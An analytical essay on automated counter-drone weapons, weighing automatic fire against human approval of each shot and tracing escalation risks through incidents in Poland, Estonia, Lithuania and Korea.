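These weapons still sometimes fire at the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that create false radar echoes, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri.

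The same rules would be much more dangerous near a town or an airport. Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second, so a two-second burst can send up to 150 rounds over nearby houses. The land version uses rounds that explode in flight, which reduces the danger, but fragments still fall to the ground.

Speed is also not a useful test when the targets are propeller-driven drones. A Shahed-136 flies at about 51 metres per second, an A-22 light aircraft at up to 61 and an airliner about to land at roughly 70. A gun beside a runway that fired at anything approaching faster than 45 metres per second would fire at all three. The software would have to recognise the kind of aircraft, which is harder than measuring its speed.

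### Automatic steering and automatic choice of target

Many reports of "autonomous" interceptors describe software that steers the interceptor to a target an operator has already chosen. The operator picks a track on a radar map and launches an interceptor drone towards it. In the last few hundred metres, image-recognition software finds the target in the drone's camera picture and steers towards it. This terminal guidance lets the interceptor finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link.

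When target selection is automatic, the software decides which track to attack. If it chooses wrongly, the weapon can hit a harmless aircraft, whereas an error in terminal guidance usually causes a miss.

The two can overlap in the last seconds. If the camera has a 30-degree field of view and starts searching 500 metres from the target, it covers a width of

2 × 500 × tan(15°) ≈ 268 metres

The software only steers the weapon if the chosen drone is alone in that area. But if a crewed aircraft hunting the same drone is also there, the software has to select which of the two to attack, even though a person chose the original target.

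### Interceptor drones and gun turrets in use

Ukraine's Octopus is a cylindrical interceptor drone with four propellers at the tail and a sensor in the nose. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, claims that it can detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each intercept, but offers no evidence. Other accounts describe more limited automation. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* says the drone uses image recognition to guide itself in the final phase. Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions* reports that, according to Ukraine's General Staff, it has an automatic target-tracking module with elements of AI.

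None of these descriptions mentions Octopus choosing its own targets. The Cipher Brief may have mistaken automatic steering for automatic target choice, but the official accounts do not disprove its claim because they do not specify who approves an intercept. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the guidance system is specifically for Shahed-type drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Deploy 8,000 Octopus Interceptor Drones Against Russian Attacks*.

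The division of work is clearer for another Ukrainian interceptor, which Fedorov announced in June 2026 after combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*, the operator selects a target and gives the command to engage, and the system then guides the drone, identifies the enemy aircraft and attacks it. The ministry says this automates 95% of the interception cycle (a share of the work, not a hit rate), and the remaining 5% includes the choice of target and the decision to attack.

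Gun turrets can automate the same steps. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian machine-gun turret presented in 2025, finds and follows a drone and calculates where to aim. Its developers have said that a prototype shot down several Shaheds, but its reliability is hard to judge without the number of attempts and wrong targets. The US Marine Corps has begun training with MADIS, a vehicle-mounted system that can jam a drone, launch a Stinger missile or fire a 30 mm cannon. Defense One reports that the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract in March 2025 to make MADIS more autonomous. A system that tracks and aims faster can still require an operator's approval to fire, and Defense One does not report that MADIS fires without it.

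Few measured results exist for any of these systems. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* cites a Reuters figure of about 1,500 Russian drones shot down by interceptor drones of all kinds, most of which may have been steered by hand. The number of launches is not given, so the success rate is unknown. It would be 75% for 2,000 launches and 25% for 6,000.

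RUSI's article also reports that clutter and poor connections to the supporting radars make guiding interceptors much harder near the ground, and that jet-powered drones may pass before an interceptor can climb to them. The General Staff says Octopus works at low altitude, according to UNN's *Ukraine scales production of Octopus-100 interceptor drones*, but that could be true even if its hit rate is lower there.

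### The case for automatic fire

Attackers can send drones faster than people can approve shots. RUSI describes an attack in which 75 Shahed-type drones flew one after another at a Patriot system in Ukraine. The defenders shot down 73 of them, but the Patriot was still damaged. In the earlier example of five Shaheds arriving together, one operator had five seconds to judge each.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued for more automation at a conference in August 2025. He wants a system that can tell threats apart, identify them and select the right weapon. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. Defense One understood him to mean defences accurate and trustworthy enough to fire without a person, but the quoted remarks don't explicitly mention the final permission to fire. Gainey also put more weight on adding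 sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomous weapons.

More sensors could solve part of the problem by detecting drones earlier. The extra time may be enough for one person to attend to every shot against a few drones, but not against 75.

Automation could also move people out of danger and free them for other work. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukraine's mobile machine-gun teams once used about 50,000 people, according to RUSI. But an operator can approve a shot from a distant bunker, so danger at the launch site is a reason to use remote control rather than to remove approval. In the near term, Ukraine aims to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country.

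An operator can approve shots remotely only while the communications link works. ARI considers jamming the strongest argument for full autonomy, but warns that nobody can stop a weapon's mistake while communications are jammed. The argument is stronger for a drone far behind enemy lines than for a turret at an air base, because a cable can connect the turret to its operator.

### The case for mandatory approval

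ARI's April 2026 paper argues that automatic weapons are riskier when they run on machine learning than when they run on fixed rules. Engineers can usually trace why a rule-based system such as Phalanx fired, but a neural network's errors on unfamiliar or disguised objects are harder to predict. The paper gives the example of Maven, a US military system that finds objects in images. Maven's early training images came from the Middle East, and developers had to add images of Ukraine before it was useful there.

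The paper proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. A Shahed flies about 255 metres in that time, and a defender with early warning can usually wait that long. But the operator facing five Shaheds had only five seconds for each one, so a sixth drone would make the minimum impossible to meet.

The proposal has large exceptions. Commanders could waive the five-second delay when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. The rule also would not apply to defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay, which could well include a gun that protects a base from a mass drone attack. So ARI and Gainey may disagree less about that gun than their headlines suggest, and more about who has to justify automatic fire.

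The evidence for a five-second minimum is also thin. ARI says people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little from having more than seven. One of the two studies it cites for this tested drivers taking over from automated cars. ARI also says that the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, but according to the British inquiry they had about a minute. If the inquiry was right, a five-second minimum would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew already had far longer.

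### Limits on area, time, height, target type and shots

Commanders can restrict an automatic weapon without approving every shot.

| Limit | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | fire towards houses or an air route | an aircraft strays in, or the weapon is misaligned |
| Time | errors on quiet days | someone leaves the weapon in automatic mode |
| Height | fire at most crewed aircraft, if the ceiling is low | aircraft fly low to land, or drones fly above the ceiling |
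| Target type | fire at birds and other aircraft | the classifier gives the wrong label |
| Number of shots | a long series of mistakes | the weapon stops during a mass attack |

Only the limit on target type depends on the classifier. The other limits can reduce the harm from the classifier's errors, but they rely on correct positions and settings. The missile system that shot down flight 752 was misaligned by more than 100 degrees, so an area limit in its software would have applied to the wrong part of the sky. Similarly, a height limit can fail if the radar measures height incorrectly.

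At the site with 10,000 harmless tracks an hour, a weapon that fired at every track labeled "drone" would engage ten harmless objects an hour if the false positive rate were 0.1%. The table shows roughly how much the limits would reduce that number as they are added one at a time. It assumes that harmless tracks are spread evenly over the area and the hour.

| Arrangement | Harmless objects engaged |
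|---|---|
| No limits | 10 an hour |
| Automatic mode only during a 20-minute attack | 3.3 per attack |
| Also confined to a tenth of the area | 0.33 per attack |
| Also confined to objects with the speed and size of a Shahed, which removes 90% of the remaining errors | 0.033 per attack, or one in 30 attacks |

Approval alone would prevent fewer mistakes in this example. An overloaded operator who approved 90% of the wrong labels would reduce mistakes from ten an hour to nine. An operator with a good camera and a list of known flights might approve only 20% of the wrong labels, which would reduce mistakes to two an hour. If this second operator worked within all three limits, the weapon would engage a harmless object in about one of every 150 attacks.

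The limits prevent some errors better than others. A speed rule excludes gulls but not light aircraft, so the few mistakes left are more likely to kill someone. Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify at a war-zone base where the airspace is closed to civil flights and few people live nearby. On an airport approach, harmless aircraft fly all day through the area where the weapon may fire, so a defender needs either approval of each shot or a method that is safe to use on the wrong target.

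A limit on the number of shots caps the damage without making any single shot more accurate. A turret that stops after two engagements can't shoot down a third harmless aircraft, but a person would have to restart it repeatedly to engage 75 drones. Each restart gives that person a chance to check what the turret has just hit.

In *Disciplined Autonomy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a counter-drone director at a defence contractor similarly favours autonomy within tight limits, with people keeping the authority to escalate. The essay does not test how well such limits work.

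### One error across many weapons

Weapons that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of object, whereas one human crew may correctly judge an aircraft that another crew misjudges. Suppose 300 turrets share a classifier that always labels one model of microlight, a very small crewed aeroplane, as a drone. If each turret encounters one every 30 days and fires automatically, the network will attack an average of ten a day. A unit with one turret would see only one error a month and might treat it as an isolated accident, so someone has to collect reports from all the units to detect the pattern.

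A limit of two shots per turret would still allow 600 shots across the network. The network therefore needs its own limit, such as a rule that returns every turret to human approval after one confirmed mistake. Asking a second turret to confirm the target doesn't help much if it has the same software and a similar view, because it will probably repeat the first turret's error. An enemy who finds a disguise that works against one turret can use it against all of them.

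Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every weapon once someone notices the fault. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the article does not specify whether any were counter-drone weapons.

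Under a memo that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also accept one another's test results, and should finish legal reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplicate work and can spread a good system faster, but it can also spread a fault that the first reviewers missed and a second review might have caught. That risk is greater if reviewers do not count a retrained classifier, or a base with different air traffic, as a material change. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons.

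### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a person supervises it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

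The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to review them before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or mass attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. Many counter-drone guns would fall under this exemption. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for allowing waivers of senior review and for leaving important terms unclear.

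A weapon's classification can depend on a setting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can operate autonomously but need approval in the field only because policy requires it. A policy change could remove the approval step without any change to the weapon.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by early September. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a hurried revision could weaken testing and human judgement. In his letter, Gallego (2026) wrote that the existing rules ensure weapons work as intended, operate within geographic limits and can be stopped. The January 2023 edition appears to be the latest made public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished its replacement.

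US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 points towards more automation. Its chapter on the future describes systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions.

### Distinction and precaution

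The law of war applies whether a person or software selects the target. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians, and may attack civilian aircraft only if they are being used for military purposes. Under the principle of precaution, forces must verify targets, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I counts defensive fire as an attack, so counter-drone guns have no general exemption from these rules. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of the same duties.

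*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the US directive requires the people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. An operator who approves each shot can verify each target. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to do much of that checking before switching it on, by finding out what else may fly in the area and how often the classifier mistakes it for a drone. Error rates measured at another site or in another season may not be enough.

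The duty to cancel an attack makes the stop command important. If a camera shows a cockpit after an interceptor drone has taken off, a supervisor with a working link can call the drone back, but a gun may have finished firing before the image arrives. Existing law does not expressly require a human to approve every shot, but a commander who switches on a weapon that can't tell drones from nearby civilian aircraft would struggle to meet either duty. In peacetime, Article 3 bis gives civil aircraft stricter protection.

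### The UN talks of November 2026

For more than a decade, countries have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a UN group of government experts wrote a report with elements for a possible agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted governments to spend one year negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, led publicly by Brazil, formally proposed negotiations.

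The conference ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

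Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is compatible with its interceptor programme, because a treaty could restrict autonomous weapons without banning those that defend against drones. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has proposed limits on target types, area, duration and scale, and human supervision with the ability to intervene in time. Until governments agree on such a treaty, the use of automatic counter-drone weapons depends on national policy and the existing law of war.

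## Escalation between states

A dispute between states escalates when it becomes more intense or spreads to new places, for example when air strikes follow a diplomatic protest. Counter-drone forces can cause escalation by shooting at the wrong aircraft, missing an attack, or helping a government blame the wrong country. Drones have crossed borders in Poland, the Baltic states and Korea in recent years, but no public account of those incidents shows an automated counter-drone decision causing escalation. Arguments for or against automation therefore depend on how the systems work and how people have behaved in similar crises.

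### How a counter-drone decision can worsen a crisis

Shooting down a crewed aircraft is probably the most dangerous mistake. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these cases to introduce research on why states respond so differently to the two kinds of loss. A classifier that reliably separates drones from crewed aircraft would reduce the risk, although it could still confuse a private light aircraft with one converted into a drone.

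A government can also recognise a drone correctly and still blame the wrong state, or mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose software is 98% certain that an intruder is a Gerbera decoy, and analysts believe that Russia sends half of the Gerberas that cross the border on purpose. The probability of a deliberate incursion is then

0.98 × 0.5 = 49%

A perfect classifier would raise it only to 50%. The direction of flight can also mislead, since a Ukrainian drone that misses its target in Russia may enter a NATO country from the Russian side.

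A missed attack can kill people and put a government under pressure to retaliate. On 17 May 2026 a drone crashed in Lithuania's Utena district after military systems failed to detect it, according to LRT's *Defence minister presses Air Force on radar gaps after drone crash* (2026). European Pravda's *Lithuanian defence ministry* (2026) reports that police found explosives at the site. Better classification helps prevent a missed attack only when a sensor has detected the drone but a person or software dismisses it.

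Shots and wreckage can land in another country. Suppose a Shahed-136 is 1 km from the border and flying towards it, and an interceptor drone chases it at 300 km/h from 1 km behind. The interceptor needs about 31 seconds to catch up. The Shahed flies about 1.6 km in that time, so the two collide about 600 metres inside the neighbouring country. Software can calculate the collision point and block the launch without recognising the target. But it needs correct positions, and Russia jams satellite navigation near its borders or transmits false signals that make receivers miscalculate their position.

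Leaders can also authorize their forces in advance to fire, and learn of a clash afterwards. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. Lin-Greenberg writes that this nearly led to US air strikes on the island's missile sites. A commander who switches on an automatic weapon goes further and approves shots at targets that have not yet appeared. A better classifier would make those shots more accurate, but leaders would still have to explain to another government a shot that none of them chose. A recording of the target's track and the label the classifier gave it might help them show that the shot was a mistake.

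### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, drones entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland had detected 21, most of them from Belarus (Liang 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski had earlier counted 19 breaches of Polish airspace.

Polish and allied forces tracked several of the drones by radar. Poland's operational commander then decided to shoot down those that could pose a threat, according to MILMAG's *Polish military engaged Russian drones over Poland* (2025). Polish and Dutch aircraft destroyed at least three. The response also relied on German Patriot batteries and Italian surveillance aircraft, according to the CFR, a US foreign-policy institute. Nobody was hurt, but falling debris damaged a house near Lublin. Liang thinks the debris probably came from a NATO missile.

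Polish authorities and several news organisations quickly identified the drones from their wreckage as Russian-made, probably Gerberas. It was harder to establish why they had crossed the border. In *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, Sikorski (2025) said that Polish and NATO air forces believed someone had deliberately aimed the drones at Poland. Russia's defence ministry replied that it had planned no strikes on Polish territory and that they could fly no more than 700 km. Belarus's chief of general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said jamming had thrown the drones off course. Russian state media promoted the theory that Ukraine had launched them to draw Poland into the war, according to *Weaken, divide and deter*, an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW.

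A classifier can't distinguish a Gerbera on a planned route into Poland from one that has lost its way, because the two look the same. Nineteen independent navigation failures in one night would be unlikely, which supports Poland's view that the flights were deliberate, but a single jammer can divert many drones. A flight plan recovered from the wreckage would be much stronger evidence than a more precise label from the classifier.

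NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia intended it. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which allows a member to call for talks when it feels threatened. On 12 September, the UN Security Council met and NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a new air-defence mission for its eastern flank. Poland also closed its border with Belarus for nearly two weeks, citing the drones among other provocations, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Poland reopens border with Belarus after two week closure* (2025). Russia and Belarus were starting a joint military exercise at the time.

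Tusk told parliament that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but that he saw no reason to think it was on the brink of war. NATO responded to the incident by sending more forces to the region, and relations worsened, but neither Poland nor its allies struck Russia or Belarus in return.

### Estonia, 19 May 2026

The first drone that NATO shot down over a Baltic state probably belonged to a friendly country. It flew from Russian airspace into south-eastern Estonia on 19 May 2026. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, told the public broadcaster ERR that Latvia had detected the drone first and passed on a warning, and that Estonian radar then found it too (quoted in Pala and Bir, 2026, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*).

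A Romanian F-16 from NATO's air-policing mission shot the drone down with one missile at 12:14, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). The Latvian National Armed Forces said that the jet's crew had identified the target by eye before firing and that a Latvian control centre had guided the aircraft. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence (2026) added that the pilots had followed the identification and approval procedures. In these accounts, people made the decision to shoot. Estonia said the jets were already on a training flight, but Romania said a NATO operations centre had scrambled them at around 11:00.

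The pilots could see that the object was a drone, but not who had launched it. Estonia said the drone was probably Ukrainian and that Russia was jamming and spoofing satellite navigation in the area. Ukraine apologised the same day, and its foreign ministry accused Russia of redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, according to Fornusek's *NATO jet downs suspected stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia*. Pevkur said Estonia had not allowed anyone to use its airspace for attacks and that Ukraine had not asked to, according to AFP's *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (2026).

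The shootdown of the Ukrainian drone caused little friction between Estonia and Ukraine. In June Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said stray Ukrainian drones were worth tolerating for the sake of Russia's defeat, according to the Ukrainian site DSnews.ua. If Estonia had assumed the drone was Russian because it came from Russian airspace, it might have accused Moscow of an attack.

The dispute with Russia still grew. At the UN that day, Russia's ambassador claimed that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and other Baltic states, and warned that NATO membership would not protect them from retaliation. Latvia called the claim "pure fiction" and summoned Russia's acting head of mission (Reuters, *Russia says Latvia risks retaliation over Ukraine drone plans*, 2026). The next day, the Kremlin's spokesman said the military was working on a response (The Moscow Times, *Russian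 Army Preparing ‘Appropriate’ Response After Latvia Accused of Hosting Ukrainian Drones*, 2026). On 22 May, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said such a situation could always "spark into something bigger" (Euromaidan Press, *Russia threatens NATO member Latvia with retaliation*).

Russia's threats were about where the drones had supposedly been launched, not about the shot over Estonia, so even a perfect record of that engagement would not have disproved the accusation against Latvia. Evidence of where each flight began would have been more useful, but short-range air-defence radars rarely provide it.

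By early December 2026, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen there, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). On 1 September, one drone flew towards the border city of Narva but turned back before crossing. Another entered south-eastern Estonia about half an hour later. Estonia activated ground-based air defences, and Turkish jets took off but did not fire, according to Myronyshena's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (2026). A weapon set to fire automatically at approaching drones could have hit the one near Narva while it was still over Russia.

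### The Vilnius alert, 20 May 2026

One day after the shootdown in Estonia, Belarus's military warned Lithuania and Latvia that drones might be approaching. Lithuanian and Latvian radars then detected an object. It crossed into Lithuania at about 09:40 and flew towards Vilnius, according to LRT's *Air alert in Vilnius lifted following drone sighting in border regions* (2026). The authorities told people in the capital to take shelter, closed the airport's airspace for about an hour and stopped trains. The president, the prime minister and members of parliament went to shelters.

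Two NATO jets took off from Ämari in Estonia with orders to find, identify and destroy the drone. A jet at 900 km/h needs about 34 minutes to cover the 510 km to Vilnius. Neither crew found a drone, and the object disappeared from radar at 11:09 near Merkinė in southern Lithuania. It might have crashed, dropped below radar coverage or left the country.

Officials also disagreed about where it had come from. The military first said Belarus, and the defence minister later suggested Latvia. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of the National Crisis Management Centre, considered Belarus most likely but said nobody could yet confirm it. The next day he told LRT (2026) that all the radar measurements indicated a drone, although searchers still had not found one. This alert ended without a confirmed explanation, unlike the one that September, when a pilot found birds.

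Lithuania did not publicly treat the flight as an attack by Belarus. Doing so because the flight had last crossed the Belarusian border would have meant accusing the country that had just sent a warning. A warning doesn't prove innocence, since a state could warn of its own drone to hide its role. The most immediate consequences were domestic. Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė apologised for communication failures, according to bne IntelliNews' *Lithuania’s PM apologises for communication failures during drone alerts*.

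Latvia's government had already fallen that month after a dispute over stray drones. The prime minister dismissed her defence minister, then lost her majority and resigned. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hybrid and kinetic threats posed by drones in Lithuania* argues that drones suit Russia's efforts to put pressure on its neighbours because they are cheap, disruptive and hard to attribute. Its account of the May incidents is better evidence of disruption than of Russian intent, because investigators traced several of the identified drones to Ukraine.

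### Looser rules for firing at drones

Governments near Russia had already begun to change their peacetime laws. On 23 September 2025, Lithuania's parliament gave its armed forces wider powers to shoot down drones. Two Gerbera drones had entered the country that July, one carrying explosives.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | aircraft being used as weapons in prohibited zones | drones breaking flight rules in prohibited or restricted zones |
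| Authority | not specified in the reports | defence minister or an "authorised person" |
| Closing airspace | less direct procedure | chief of defence can request a restricted zone at once |

LRT's *Lithuanian military gets legal powers to shoot down drones in peacetime* (2025) describes the old and new conditions. Reuters' *Lithuania authorises army to shoot down drones violating its airspace* (2025) describes the old rule slightly differently, as requiring a drone to be armed or pose an imminent danger to an important site. An AFP report carried by Kyiv Post is the source for the option of an authorised person, and gives 1 October as the date from which the new powers applied.

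The law does not require the military to fire at every intruder, and the defence ministry said it would use force only when absolutely necessary and would take precautions to protect people and property. But the change makes classification more important. Defenders previously had to judge whether an aircraft was dangerous, whereas now recognising it as a drone in a closed zone can be enough to permit a shot. A light aircraft mislabelled as a drone therefore loses some of its protection. Closing the zone to civil aircraft reduces this danger because it keeps out most harmless traffic, although a lost pilot may still fly in.

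By 27 May 2026 Lithuania had not shot down any of the drones that had entered its airspace in 2025 or 2026, according to LRT's *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president* (2026). President Gitanas Nausėda said that day that the country was prepared to do so, even with expensive missiles. Lithuanian intelligence had by then concluded that two earlier drones had entered by mistake, DW reports. That finding makes retaliation against the sender harder to justify, but it doesn't make shooting down a drone wrong, because a drone that enters by mistake can still kill someone.

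Latvia relaxed a different limit in March 2025. Its police had been allowed to stop a drone only during an attack, but a new law also let them act against a potential threat, according to the Latvian parliament's statement *Police to be authorised to land or neutralise drones* (Saeima, 2025). After the incursion into Poland, the European Parliament went further and recommended shooting down Russian drones and aircraft that violate European borders, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) reports. If a state applied that recommendation to a crewed Russian aircraft, Russia would probably respond very differently than it does to losing a Gerbera drone.

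### Drones across the Korean border

The two Koreas never signed a peace treaty after their war of 1950–53, and they dispute each other's military activity along the border. On 26 December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed into the South, and one reached northern Seoul. South Korea sent up jets and helicopters and fired about 100 rounds, but shot none down. One of its light attack aircraft crashed after take-off, and both crew members ejected.

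South Korea sent its own drones across the border the same day. On 27 December its air force scrambled aircraft again in response to what turned out to be a flock of birds. The UN Command, which helps to oversee the armistice, later found that both Koreas had broken the armistice by flying drones across the border. But it considered South Korea's attempt to shoot down the intruding drones over South Korean territory to be consistent with the armistice.

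Better classification might have prevented the alarm over the birds, but not the return flight, because nobody in Seoul seriously doubted whose drones they were. If an automatic weapon had shot at the birds, the direct harm would have been small, but firing close to the border on a tense day could have looked like an attack.

A later case shows how hard it is to judge a sender's purpose from a drone. In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of using drones to drop leaflets over Pyongyang, and Seoul refused to confirm the flights. In November 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol over the flights, accusing him of trying to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law, which he denied. North Korean officers could not have learned from identifying the aircraft correctly that domestic politics in the South might explain the mission.

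### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment to test whether losing a drone leads to less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five. Each team played US military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia.

In every game, Katunia used a ground-launched missile to shoot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four randomly assigned teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same. Observers recorded the discussions and asked each team the same questions afterwards.

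| Team's response | Drone lost, 4 teams | Crewed aircraft lost, 3 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery operation | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone still wanted to respond. Their proposals included a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. Several players feared that doing nothing would invite another attack. But one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." "The gloves are off," said an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew.

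The contrast is striking for such a small experiment. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group. The result may still not generalize, because all the players represented the United States and advised a commander instead of governing a country, and nobody played out Katunia's response.

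Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose from five responses that ranged from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived and was rescued or captured, so deaths can't explain the whole difference.

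Iran's shooting down of a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk on 20 June 2019 is a real case outside Europe that fits the pattern. The Global Hawk is a large surveillance drone, and this one was worth about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) recounts that tensions were already high after the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. Other considerations may have influenced Trump, but losing such an expensive aircraft evidently did not force a military response.

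Neither the wargames nor the survey varied whether a person or a machine fired the missile, so they can't show whether leaders would forgive an automated mistake more easily than a human one, or suspect the other side of using software as an excuse. The experiments with AI advice on aircraft identification tested individual operators, so they don't answer these questions either. For counter-drone systems, the wargames mainly support giving much more weight to the error of labelling a crewed aircraft as a drone than to other classification errors.

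### Restraint after a loss and the number of incidents

The restraint in the wargames can encourage more confrontations, because leaders who expect little retaliation when a drone is shot down may send more of their own and shoot down more of their opponents'. Lin-Greenberg accepts this argument. In *Wargame of Drones* he mentions a separate game in which players were more willing to attack a rival's drones, and Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports his view that drones lead to more frequent but generally smaller confrontations. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly warns that armed drones may make leaders more willing to use force because it seems less risky.

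The total risk depends on both the number of incidents and the danger of each. Suppose two crewed incursions a year each have a 5% chance of causing a serious military clash. The chance of at least one clash is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

If drones reduce the chance per incident to 0.5% but increase the number of incidents to 20, the yearly risk is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%

If incidents became ten times as common and each became a tenth as dangerous, the total danger would stay the same. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the 39 drone entries into Estonia show that incidents can be numerous even when the sender says none were intentional.

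Analysts who favour a firmer response think restraint encourages Russia. Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki (2025), in *Russia’s drone incursions*, argue that a weak response to the Polish incident would embolden Russia. OSW believes Moscow has interpreted restrained responses as fear of escalation. Clingendael's *What the Russian drone incursion into Poland means for NATO* (2025) describes Russia as gradually testing NATO's limits, but also stresses the need to manage escalation. These are interpretations of Russian motives, and no single explanation covers every incursion, because some of the drones that entered the Baltic states were stray Ukrainian ones.

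A state can shoot down an intruding drone and still show restraint towards the state that sent it, as Poland did in 2025 and Estonia did in 2026. Restraint becomes harder if falling debris kills someone, if the target turns out to have a crew, or if the weapon crosses the border.

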